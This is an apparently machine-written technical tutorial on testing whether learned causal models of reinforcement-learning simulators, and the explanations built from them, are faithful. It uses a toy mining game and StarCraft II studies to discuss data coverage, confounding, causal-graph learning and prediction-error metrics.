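# How to check that a learned causal model, and the explanations drawn from it, are faithful to a simulated environment

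## Learned causal models, simulators and the meaning of faithfulness

A learned causal model is a set of variables, a graph of which variable depends on which, and equations fitted to data. The data may come from a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reward. Researchers use the model to explain what happens in the simulated world, and often why an agent acts as it does, because simulators are hard to interpret directly. For instance, the interface to the strategy game StarCraft II supplies hundreds of variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) reduced them to six before learning a causal graph for one of the game's mini-games.

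An explanation drawn from a learned causal model can persuade people and still be false. The fitted equations may misdescribe the simulator, or the agent may act for reasons that the model leaves out. Anyone with access to the simulator can test for many of these errors, but the right test depends on what the explanation is about.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The agents learn by reinforcement, meaning that they act, receive rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more of them. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, which Saulières (2025) sets out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A state s describes the situation at one time step, usually as a list of features. An action a is what the agent chooses to do. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the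 immediate reward as a number. The agent chooses by a policy π, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over time.

Yu and colleagues illustrate these parts with the vacuum world, a textbook example with two squares and a vacuum cleaner. Its state has three variables: position (1 or 2), clean₁ and clean₂ (each true or false). The one action variable can be Left, Right or Suck. Suppose the cleaner is on square 1, which is clean, and square 2 is dirty. Right moves the cleaner to square 2, and Suck then cleans that square. If the cleaner instead tries to go Left from square 1, it hits the edge of the world, which produces an extra outcome, failure. The user chooses the reward, which might be one point for each square cleaned, minus one for each failure.

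### Causal graphs and interventions

A structural causal model describes the same little world as a set of mechanisms. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four items: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines; a function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

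v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the values of the variable's parents, the endogenous variables on which it directly depends, and u_i for its background factors. The arrow is an assignment. Changing a parent can change the child, while changing the child leaves the parent alone. An arrow drawn from every parent to its child gives the causal graph.

In the vacuum world, Yu and colleagues treat the current state and the action as inputs, and the equations determine the next state and the outcome. Supposing that dirt never comes back, the equations are:

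- position′ ← 1 after Left, 2 after Right, and position after Suck
- clean₁′ ← true if clean₁ is true, or if position = 1 and the action is Suck; otherwise false
- clean₂′ ← the same, with 2 in place of 1
- failure ← true for Left at position 1 or Right at position 2; otherwise false

The graph therefore has arrows into clean₁′ from clean₁, position and the action, but none from clean₂. Omitting that arrow is a strong claim, because it means that dirtying or cleaning the second square can never change the first square's next condition while everything else is held fixed.

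An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how this differs from observation. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. If we observe that X is 2, both dice must show 1, so Y must be 0. If someone instead misreports the sum as 2, regardless of what the dice show, that is the intervention do(X = 2). It doesn't change the dice, so the probability that Y is 0 remains 1/6.

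### A toy mining game

Consider a mining game with two state variables, workers and money. At each step the player hires one worker, dismisses one or holds, at no cost, and the change takes effect at the next step. Meanwhile every worker present brings in 5 units:

money′ = money + 5 × workers

The reward is the money gained in the step, and nothing is random. The logged data are the states, actions and rewards recorded while running a one-line policy that starts with 12 workers and always holds. Every record therefore has 12 workers, and money rises by 60 each step.

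The true rule fits this log perfectly, but so do money′ = money + 60, in which workers have no effect, and money′ = money + 10 × workers − 60, in which they have twice their true effect. More logging under the same policy cannot distinguish these equations, because the problem is the data's coverage, meaning the range of states and actions in the data.

Yu and colleagues found a real example of this in their StarCraft II mini-game, where the aim is to produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. Their learned graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money at the next step, although human players consider it common sense that more workers bring in more income. They attributed the missing arrow to the agent having explored too little of what happens when it builds more workers.

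### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. We can ask a question at each level about the mining game.

| Level | Question about the game | Answer in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | In the log, how much does money grow in a step with 12 workers? | 60 |
| Doing (intervention) | How much will money grow in a step if we set workers to 6? | 30 |
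| Imagining (counterfactual) | At one recorded step money went from 300 to 360. What would it have reached with 6 workers? | 330 |

Data from one level are rarely enough to answer a question at a higher level. The mining log, for example, contains the answer for 12 workers but nothing about 6. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, there is another that agrees with it on everything at the lower level but disagrees on something at a higher level. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception.

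A log can mislead even when it contains the state and action in question. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that any standard reinforcement learning environment fits into a structural causal model. The logged policy is then the function that determines the action, and running a different policy is an intervention that replaces that function. In their example, a manager decides each day whether to restock a shop, and a hidden operating error affects both the order and the next day's stock. In the log, the shop is full with probability 0.1 the day after it was empty and the manager ordered nothing. If someone intervenes on an empty day and forces the order to zero, the probability is 0.82. The probabilities differ because the manager's not ordering was a sign that no error had occurred, while a forced order of zero gives no information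 about the error. Anyone running a simulator can guard against this by recording everything the logged policy acted on.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions usually look ahead, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred. Two models that no experiment can tell apart can still give opposite answers to a counterfactual question. In their 2021 chapter, Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, under both models. In the first model, a coin flip decides whether each patient recovers, and the treatment has no effect. In the second, a patient whose coin lands heads recovers only if treated, and one whose coin lands tails recovers only if untreated. If a patient was treated and died, the first model implies that they would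 have died without the treatment too, while the second implies that they would certainly have survived without it.

This difficulty does not arise in the mining game because nothing in it is random. To answer a counterfactual question, one starts from the recorded state and changes the number of workers. If each worker's yield were partly random, the question would be about the same step with the same random draws.

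### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is a property of the model. It is how closely the model's predictions match what the simulator does, and it means little until one names the variables, the interventions and the time span. Along the logged run of the mining game, money′ = money + 60 has perfect fidelity for any number of steps. Under interventions on workers it fails at once. (Writers on interpretability often use "fidelity" for something else, the rate at which a simple stand-in reproduces another model's decisions.)

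An explanation is faithful if its causal claims are true of the thing it explains. Its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on this distinction for language-processing systems, where a faithful explanation reflects how the system really reached its output. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the system reached its prediction.

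Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users do better with explanations does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

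A readable model isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. This applies to causal graphs, which look like explanations whether or not their arrows are right. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and the practical question is how faithful it is and for which cases.

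### What an explanation is about

An explanation may concern the environment's dynamics, the agent's behaviour or the computation inside the agent. In the mining game, "More workers bring in more money" is a statement about dynamics, which one can test by running the simulator with different numbers of workers. "This policy stays at 12 workers however much money it has" is about behaviour, which one can test by giving the policy different states and recording its actions. "The policy stays at 12 because it expects workers to be profitable" is about the inner computation. This last statement is false, however much evidence supports the other two, because the policy is a one-line rule that contains no expectations.

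Saulières finds no agreed taxonomy in the field and sorts more than 250 papers by whether a method explains a whole policy, one sequence of play or a single action. A method of any of these kinds might describe only behaviour or might make claims about the agent's internal workings, a distinction the research literature does not use to group methods.

Some authors state what their model is meant to explain. Yu and colleagues remark that an earlier method for learning a sparse causal graph improves understanding of the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, set out to explain behaviour with an action influence model, a causal model that has separate equations for each action. Their agents are model-free, meaning they learn a policy without learning a model of how the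 environment works. One of their sample explanations is that a StarCraft II agent built supply depots because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This explanation is drawn from a causal chain, which is a path through the graph from the action through state variables to a reward, but the agent never used the causal model that contains it. The chain may be true of the game, and may even help to predict the agent's next move, but on its own it is not evidence about the computation that picked the action.

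Yu and colleagues try to close this gap by training the agent with the same causal model that supplies the explanations, which they say makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. That is a reasonable hope, but it needs to be tested separately, because the policy is still separate from the model and may have learned behaviours that do not appear in any causal chain.

It is easy to make claims about an agent's inner computation from the outside. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and according to a well-known story, trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, and found that one agent's map was bright around the tunnel. When they mirrored the bricks in the game's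 state, the bright pattern did not appear at the tunnel's new position. They also collected 46 claims about agents from papers that relied on such maps, and found that only 3 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

### Why a simulator is a good place to check

Many of these tests are hard or impossible outside a simulator. The usual reason, given in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's levels, is that we cannot take people who have had a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it. In a simulator, we can save a state, run a step with 12 workers, then restore the state and run the step with 6, so that both results come from the same moment of the same game. If the program draws random numbers, we can supply the same draws again. In principle, anyone who has the full mechanisms can compute any causal quantity, at all three levels, by running them.

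Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, recommend large software systems as test beds partly for this reason. Each experiment is recoverable, so researchers can apply several treatments to essentially identical units and observe the outcome of each. Researchers had made little use of such opportunities. Their survey included 91 papers from 2014 to 2018 that evaluated a causal modelling method, but only 13 compared the method's output with the results of interventions.

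The same authors are wary of synthetic data because researchers tend to generate data that match the assumptions of their own algorithms, and no generator includes influences that nobody thought of. This objection is much weaker when the goal is to explain the simulator itself, because the simulator is then the ground truth, oddities included. It applies again when someone uses the explanation outside the simulator, since a causal model can be faithful to a driving simulator but wrong about driving on real roads.

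Setting the state also takes care. Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state and let the game draw the picture, because blurring or masking pixels produces images the game would never draw, and the network's response to those may mean little. A state set by hand can be just as unnatural, for example if someone put the vacuum cleaner on a third square. They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. In the mining game, a test of the workers' effect would be a fat-hand intervention if it also reset the money.

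## How causal models are learned from an environment and turned into explanations

Turning a log into an explanation takes five steps: choosing the variables, deciding which depend on which, fitting the equations, tracing a path from an action to a reward, and putting that path into words. An early error usually carries through to the explanation because each step relies on the earlier results. The two StarCraft II projects introduced above differ mainly in where the graph of dependencies comes from. Madumal and colleagues have people draw it, while Yu and colleagues learn it from the log.

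| Step | Madumal and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose variables | 9 state variables, 4 actions | 6 state variables, 1 action variable | An omitted variable drives several of the chosen ones |
| Draw arrows | By hand | By statistical tests on the log | Missing or false arrows |
| Fit equations | One regression per variable and action | One neural network per predicted variable | Equations that hold only where the agent has been |
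| Trace a chain | Follow the arrows to a reward | Simulate ahead, then follow the arrows | Credit to one action for the effects of later ones |
| Put it into words | Fill in a template | Fill in a template | Claims about motives that nobody tested |

### A graph drawn by hand

Madumal and colleagues' agent plays a simplified StarCraft II match. Its causal model has variables for the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and the agent's own units (Aₙ), among others. Depots increase the number of units a player can support, and barracks train soldiers. Two more variables count the enemy units and buildings that the agent has destroyed (D_u and D_b). These two are the reward variables, because no arrows leave them.

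Each arrow is labelled with an action. For example, the arrows from S and B to Aₙ apply only when the agent trains units. The model therefore needs separate equations for each action.

The method learns the equations from data recorded during the agent's own training. The agent stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state. The method draws these records at random and uses each one to update only the equations for the action it contains. For example, a record of building a depot updates a single equation, which predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. The equations can be linear regressions, decision trees or small neural networks.

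To explain why the agent built a depot, the method starts at S, the variable that the action changes directly, and follows the arrows to the reward variables:

S → Aₙ → D_u and D_b

For a longer chain, the method keeps only the first and last arrows, so that the user doesn't have to read every intermediate variable.

To answer a "why not" question, the method compares the actual state with a hypothetical one. In the worked example, a user asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks. The actual state is W = 12, S = 1, B = 2, Aₙ = 22, D_u = 10, D_b = 7, and the hypothetical state is identical except that S = 3. The method keeps only the difference, one depot versus three, and uses it to fill in a template. The resulting explanation, mentioned earlier, gives having more depots as the immediate aim and destroying more units and buildings as the goal.

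The source of the 3 is not obvious. Under the published definition, one keeps the current values of the variables that feed the barracks action, then uses the equations to simulate the action's effects. That would change the number of barracks and leave the depots at 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Madumal and colleagues write that the explanation needs the optimal or maximum value of S at that moment, so the 3 is probably the depot equation's output for 12 workers.

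If so, there is some reason to doubt the number. In the game, building a depot adds one to the depot count however many workers there are. An equation whose only input is the number of workers cannot express that rule and can only summarise how many depots this agent tends to have by the time it has 12 workers. The explanation would then present the agent's habit as a reason for its action. Nobody ran the game with three depots to see whether barracks became the better choice.

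Madumal and colleagues want equations good enough to explain particular decisions, not an exact model of the game. They argue that people can specify the direction of causation much more easily than the full dynamics. They acknowledge two limits, that people must supply the graph in advance and that the StarCraft equations rest on a strong assumption of linearity. The first is more serious for faithfulness, because more data cannot restore an arrow that the person drawing the graph forgot.

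### Finding the arrows by statistical test

Yu and colleagues remove the need for an expert by learning one graph from the log for all actions together, then working out which arrows matter under each action. Splitting the log by action and learning a graph from each part would leave little data for rare actions, and it would be impossible when actions are continuous, like the throttle of an engine.

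The inputs u are the current state variables and the action variables. The outputs v are the next state variables and any other outcomes. For each input uᵢ and output vⱼ, the rule is:

uᵢ is a parent of vⱼ ⇔ uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent, given all the other inputs

The rule keeps the arrow from uᵢ to vⱼ if uᵢ still helps to predict vⱼ once every other input is known. Suppose the player in the mining game hires a worker whenever money exceeds 500. Money then predicts the next number of workers, although it affects that number only through the player's action. Given the current number of workers and the action, money doesn't improve the prediction, so the rule correctly omits the arrow from money to workers. Yu and colleagues point out that such correlations arise even when the agent acts at random, because the current state variables share a history.

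They prove that the rule recovers the right graph under three assumptions:

- **Complete inputs.** The next state depends only on the recorded state and action, plus chance.
- **Independent outputs.** Given the inputs, the output variables arise independently, so no arrows run between variables of the same step.
- **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from coincidence. (This is a technical property of data, unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.)

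They also prove that the graph is the same whatever policy produced the log, provided that the assumptions hold. The mining log with 12 workers in every record, which could not reveal the workers' effect, is not a counterexample because it violates the third assumption, faithfulness. The number of workers never varies, so it is trivially independent of the money at the next step, even though the simulator contains an arrow between them. The faithfulness assumption therefore implicitly requires good coverage.

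Yu and colleagues cite a result that violations of faithfulness are extremely unlikely. This is reassuring for a probability distribution drawn at random, but less so for a trained policy, because training tends to keep an agent in a few situations and make its variables depend on one another.

Even when every variable varies in the log, the rule can miss an arrow if two variables always change together. Suppose we add a clock to the mining game, and the player starts with no workers and hires one at every step. The log then contains every number of workers from 0 upwards, but that number always equals the clock reading. Given the clock, the number of workers never varies, so the rule again finds no arrow from workers to money. Finding the arrow requires records in which the number of workers differs while the clock, the money and the action stay the same. This problem could arise in practice,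 since Yu and colleagues' StarCraft state includes the game time.

With a finite log, a test can only give stronger or weaker evidence of dependence, and a threshold η sets how much evidence is enough. The paper contradicts itself about how η affects the graph. The main text first says that a smaller η gives a sparser graph, then describes a theorem in Appendix C as showing that a smaller η gives a denser and more accurate one. The proof in the appendix supports the first reading, because it shows that the parents found with the smaller threshold are a subset of those found with the larger. That reading also matches the usual convention for statistical tests, in which a lower threshold requires stronger evidence to accept a dependence.

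The theorem itself concerns accuracy. Let PA\* be the true parents of a variable, and let PA¹ and PA² be the parents found with thresholds η₁ ≤ η₂. For well-trained equations f,

E[ KL( f(PA\*) ‖ f(PA¹) ) ] ≥ E[ KL( f(PA\*) ‖ f(PA²) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The sparser graph predicts no better than the denser one, and often worse. The proof treats false parents as useless for prediction, which is not always right. A false parent that moves together with an omitted true parent can improve the predictions a good deal. The inequality survives, but accuracy on the log can then favour a graph with a wrong arrow in it.

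### From the graph to a causal chain

Each output variable then gets a neural network that takes its parents as inputs. The network uses attention, a way of weighting inputs, to represent how the dependencies change with the action. It turns each parent state variable into a contribution vector cᵢ. From the action it computes a contribution vector c_a and a query vector q. Each state variable also has a key vector kᵢ, which is fixed after training. The weights are

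αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₗ exp(kₗ · q))  for each parent state variable

α_a = 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(kₗ · q))  for the action

and the network combines the contributions as

h = Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ + α_a c_a

A last layer converts h into a probability distribution for the output, given by a mean and variance if the output is a number, or by a probability for each category if it is categorical. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible.

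Suppose a variable has two parent state variables, and that under some action the products kᵢ · q are 2 and −1. The parents' weights are then about 0.84 and 0.04, and the action's weight is about 0.11. A second threshold, τ, removes parents whose weights fall below it, so with τ = 0.1 the explanation for this action would leave out the second parent. Raising τ removes arrows from the explanation, whereas raising η adds arrows to the graph.

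The weights are an imperfect guide to causal influence. The contribution vectors can have any length, so a parent with a small weight and a large vector can still affect the prediction substantially. The weights also depend only on the action, because the keys are constants. In StarCraft II, a player needs at least one supply depot before building barracks, so the first depot matters far more than the tenth, but the weight on depots is the same in both situations.

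To explain an action, Yu and colleagues build the causal chain as follows:

1. Starting from the current state and the action in question, the model predicts the most likely next state, the policy chooses the next action, and the two alternate for a set number of steps. Where the real continuation is on record, they can use that instead.
2. At each step, they draw the arrows whose weights exceed τ under that step's action.
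3. At the first step, they omit all arrows into variables that the action does not affect.
4. They search for every path from the starting state to the rewards of interest. Together these paths form the causal chain.

One causal chain from StarCraft explains why the agent built supply depots. The number of depots immediately rises from 7 to 11, and money falls from 505 to 330. The number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three. After four steps, the number of marines has risen from 0 to 6, which earns a reward of 6. The short version includes only the final effect, that building depots would eventually cause the number of marines to increase from 0 to 6.

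That wording overstates the depots' effect. The depots made the barracks and marines possible, but the agent still had to build the barracks and train the marines. The depots' effect is the difference between what followed and what would have followed a different first action. Yu and colleagues define a contrastive explanation that makes this comparison by replacing the first action and simulating again with the same policy. This form of explanation is better, although the alternative future still comes from the learned model.

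### What a log can identify

A causal quantity is identifiable if one can calculate it from the available data and the stated assumptions. The conditions for identifying the effects of actions are fairly mild. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, notes that a model can learn these effects from a log without causal machinery if the model receives the full state, nothing unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome, and the log covers the relevant states and actions.

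Hidden variables break the second condition, as the operating error did in the shop example. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference between observing and forcing an action a in state s, when a hidden variable U affects both the action and the reward R, as

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

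Only the last factor differs, because only an observed action is evidence about U.

Suppose the mine has a rich seam in half of all steps, worth 8 units per worker, and a poor seam in the rest, worth 2. The player can see the seam, but the log omits it. With 10 workers present, the player hires in 90% of rich steps and 10% of poor ones. Income then averages 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 in steps with a hire and 26 in steps without one. But a new worker only starts at the next step, so hiring has no effect on current income. Average income would be 50 whether the player was forced to hire or forbidden to.

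If the log does record the seam, one can compare actions within rich steps and within poor steps, then average the results, weighted by how often each kind of seam occurs. This is called back-door adjustment. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also describe methods for variables that nobody can record. These methods use an observed intermediate variable or measurements that correlate with the hidden one. They need further assumptions, and someone who controls the simulator can usually avoid them.

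Simplifying a simulator creates hidden variables even when everything in the program can be observed. When Yu and colleagues cut hundreds of StarCraft variables to six, each discarded variable became a possible common cause of those that remained. If a discarded variable persists over time and affects two of the six, the current value of one may help predict the next value of the other, in which case the independence rule will draw a false arrow between them. *CausalXRL* (2026), which also learns a graph to explain an agent, likewise assumes that its variables include everything relevant.

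Explanations also contain claims that go beyond the effects of actions. "More barracks led to more marines" is a claim about what would happen if someone set the number of barracks. Neither StarCraft project set that number directly. In both, the policy varied the actions, and the state variables changed as a result.

This is less of an obstacle when the state is complete, because setting workers to 6 produces another state, and a model that predicts correctly from every state will predict correctly from that one. But the log may contain no state with 6 workers and plenty of money. If the agent had 6 workers only early in the game, we cannot use the data to separate the effect of having few workers from the effect of being early.

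Policies produce such entanglements by themselves. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a T-shaped maze. At the start, a green or purple signal tells the agent which of two goals gives a reward of +1. The other gives −1. If the agent moves at random, predicting the reward requires both the signal and the agent's location. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location reveals the signal and is enough to predict the reward perfectly.

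A causal model fitted to the trained agent's log could therefore omit the arrow from signal to reward without losing accuracy. Suau and colleagues prove that a state description under a fixed policy never needs more variables than one for the whole environment, and sometimes needs fewer. The agents also ignored the signal when choosing a goal, so when the researchers added ice that made them slip from one path to the other, they could no longer choose the right one.

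### Missing and false arrows in practice

Yu and colleagues' learned causal model lacks an arrow from workers to money. The log used to learn the model grew throughout training, by 120 game steps in each of 200 rounds, or about 24,000 steps in all, so it did not come from a single fixed policy. They attribute the missing arrow to too little exploration, which they could test by starting the game with different numbers of workers. Without this arrow, no causal chain in the model can justify building workers by the income they bring.

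In a second case, a lunar lander game, the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down gently. The researchers fitted the causal model after training, using 150,000 samples from the finished policy with some noise added. The tests found no parents for the outcome variable that records whether the craft is at rest, so that variable cannot appear in any causal chain.

Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that the policy gave too little opportunity to reveal what causes resting. They also conclude that resting is "not an important consideration in the agent's policy", which does not follow. The game rewards the agent for coming to rest, but a craft does so at most once per flight, so even an agent that aimed for rest on every flight would leave very few records of it. The absence of parents is evidence about the log, so finding out what matters to the agent requires testing the agent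 itself, for example by recording how it acts in states just before rest.

The opposite error appeared when they skipped the independence tests, made every input a parent of every output, and relied on the attention weights to identify which inputs mattered. For the action of building supply depots, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a parent of the number of depots. The resulting explanation was that the number of depots becomes 4 because the game time is 140. The agent always built more depots as the game went on, so time was a good predictor, and training rewards good predictors whether or not they are causes. The network made the same mistake about money, which also tended to accumulate with time.

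With the independence tests in place, the only arrow from time went to its own next value. The tests remove false arrows like these because they measure what time adds once the current number of depots and the action are given. They don't help with the workers, because recovering a missing arrow requires new data. The tests also improved the recovery of known dependencies in a small artificial environment.

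### Getting better data

The easiest way to record a wider range of behavior in a log is to make the agent act partly at random. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) did this in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* with teams of agents that have to coordinate, for example by opening two doors in order. Each agent follows an expert policy with probability 1 − σ and acts at random with probability σ. The hidden variable here is the agents' unrecorded intentions, and the random actions don't depend on them.

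In all three of their environments, the error in the learned graph fell steadily as σ rose. Adding more episodes at the same σ made almost no difference, just as more logging under the always-hold policy would not help in the mining game. The number of extra episodes needed to offset a lower σ grows quickly with the number of agents. For N episodes and n agents, they derive an error bound proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ), so with three agents, halving σ requires eight times as many episodes to keep the same bound. They prove this only for small discrete environments and treat it as rough guidance elsewhere. Very high values of σ also made some models perform worse when the environment changed.

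In their comparison of 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better under unfamiliar policies, but only because a higher σ improved both. On the same data, with the full state visible, a model without a graph predicted as well as one with a learned graph. Good predictions in unfamiliar conditions are therefore weak evidence that a graph's arrows are right.

One of their experiments shows how the choice of variables can hide a cause completely. A door opens three steps after an agent presses a switch. The model recovered none of the true mechanism when its inputs reached back fewer than three steps, and about 60% once they reached back three.

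It also matters when in training the log is collected. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared data from the final version of a robot policy with data from an earlier version whose behavior was more varied. Dynamics models trained on the earlier version's data had lower errors on held-out episodes, at every prediction horizon and on both tasks. The researchers kept the failed attempts because they also show what an action leads to. These results count against building an explanatory model from the finished policy alone, as in the lunar lander case.

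Random actions still affect state variables only indirectly, but a simulator lets researchers set them directly. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit in a simulated row of dominoes by adding either 1,800 or 3,600 records to the same initial observations. The method recovered the true graph with either number when the added records came from setting individual variables, but six edges still had no direction when they came from more passive observation. Strategically choosing which variables to set took no fewer records than setting them in turn.

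Part of that advantage is specific to their problem. Their images show the dominoes after everything has settled, so time order can't help determine which way a causal arrow points. In a step-by-step log, causes come before effects, so time order settles most of the directions. Setting the variables would then help mainly by adding combinations of values that the policy never produces.

Madapathi's experiments suggest that a method can recover nearly all of a causal graph when data from interventions are plentiful. In artificial systems with 10 variables, a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value in about half the training steps. The method recovered every arrow, with no false ones, in all 15 runs. With 20 variables, it missed 2 to 4 of roughly 60 arrows. These results depended on giving the method the right variables. When it had to invent its own from the same observations, it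 predicted worse than ordinary models without a graph, because setting an invented variable did not correspond to setting a real one.

An earlier version of the same paper reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, a claim Madapathi has since withdrawn. The model had learned an empty graph, with no arrows, in every run. The benchmark did not reveal this because it only tested whether a model predicted that setting a variable to a value gives it that value.

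### Dependencies that change with the state

Even with perfect data, a single causal graph can misdescribe an environment where some dependencies hold only part of the time. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. A single graph fitted to all the data will contain an arrow from pushing to opening, because pushing sometimes opens the door. An explanation based on that arrow will be false when the door is locked.

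Several recent methods learn a graph that depends on the current state. *SPARTAN* (2024) does so with a transformer. According to *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), the network uses the current state to compute a probability for each possible arrow, samples arrows with those probabilities, and blocks all information flow along the missing ones. A penalty on the number of connecting paths keeps the graph sparse. *Causal Process Models* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning inside the model to construct a new graph of interactions at every time step. These graphs can differ between two states in which the agent takes the same action, unlike Yu and colleagues' attention weights.

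A state-dependent graph needs even more coverage, because each arrow must be learned separately for each kind of situation. Zhao and colleagues address both problems by sorting states into a limited number of groups, learning one graph for each group, and giving the agent a bonus for visiting states where the graph is uncertain. An arrow with probability 0.5 adds 1 bit to the bonus, while one with probability 0.99 adds 0.08 bits. The agent then sets a variable to a new value and compares what happens next with what the model predicted would happen without the change.

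They tested this in an artificial chemistry environment where the true graph depends on the state of the objects. With two of the objects' values corrupted, the method predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, against 58% for the best competitor, though results varied widely between the eight runs. Removing the check by intervention lowered accuracy to 48%. In another version of the environment, removing it made no real difference (50.6% without the check and 49.8% with it), so the check's value seems to depend on the structure of the environment. Allowing too few groups of states lowered accuracy markedly, because the method merged situations that have different graphs, while allowing too many did little harm.

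An agent cannot reach some states through its own actions. For example, it may have no way to unlock a door that the person running the simulator can unlock. Zhao and colleagues leave open how these unreachable states affect the learned graph.

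## Measuring errors in predicted transitions and rewards

The simplest way to check a learned causal model is to give it a state and an action from the simulator and compare its predicted next state with the simulator's. Most papers report some version of this comparison. The scores are easy to misread because a model with no causal knowledge can score nearly as well as a perfect model.

### One-step error and its baselines

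For a single variable x, the usual measure is the mean squared error over n test records:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x̂′ − x′)²

Here x′ is the simulator's next value and x̂′ is the model's prediction. Since the result is in squared units, researchers often convert it to

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(x′)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

R² compares a model's errors with those of always predicting the average, which is a weak baseline when a variable changes slowly. In the mining game with 12 workers, money rises by 60 each step. Over 100 steps, a model that predicts no change in money is wrong by 60 every time, yet its R² is 0.9988 because 60 is tiny compared with the spread of money over the whole game. A model that adds 30 per step, half the true income, gets 0.9997.

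A fairer baseline is "nothing changes". Replacing the variance with that baseline's squared error gives a skill score:

skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(nothing changes)

The model with half the true income now scores 0.75, and the frozen one scores 0. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, do something similar by dividing each variable's error by the standard deviation of its one-step change. (That would fail on the mining log, where the change is always 60 and its standard deviation is zero.)

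Bai and Xiong also tested a planner whose model was a "null program", which returns the state unchanged. On a task of picking up and placing a cube, the planner still succeeded 69% of the time, because the first plan it considered was already sensible. With two of their three language models, none of the six earlier methods they tested beat that figure. A success rate in the sixties on this task is therefore not evidence of a decent model.

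Squared error also ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low. As noted earlier, two false equations fit the mining log: money′ = money + 60 and money′ = money + 10 × workers − 60. With w workers, the first is off by 60 − 5w and the second by 5w − 60. These errors are equal in size for every w, so squared error can't distinguish the equations on any test set. But the first equation gives workers no effect, while the second gets the direction of their effect right and doubles its size. Plotting the signed error against the number of workers shows the difference.

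### Scoring predictions of random outcomes

Squared error is a poor measure when the simulator is random. In the mine whose seam is rich in half of all steps and poor in the rest, ten workers bring in either 80 or 20. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 50, an income that never occurs.

Log-likelihood avoids this by scoring the whole predicted distribution. It is the average of log p̂(x′ | s, a), the log of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives each seam probability 0.5 scores −0.69 per step. One that gives the rich seam 0.9 averages −1.20, and one that gives the poor seam probability 0 scores minus infinity the first time that seam appears.

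The best possible score here is −0.69 rather than 0, because no model can predict the seam. Log-likelihood therefore needs an upper baseline as well as a lower one. We can estimate the upper baseline by restoring the simulator to the same state many times and recording how much the outcomes vary. The average difference between this baseline and the model's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulator and the model. For continuous variables, the score also depends on the units, so only differences between models' scores on the same data are meaningful.

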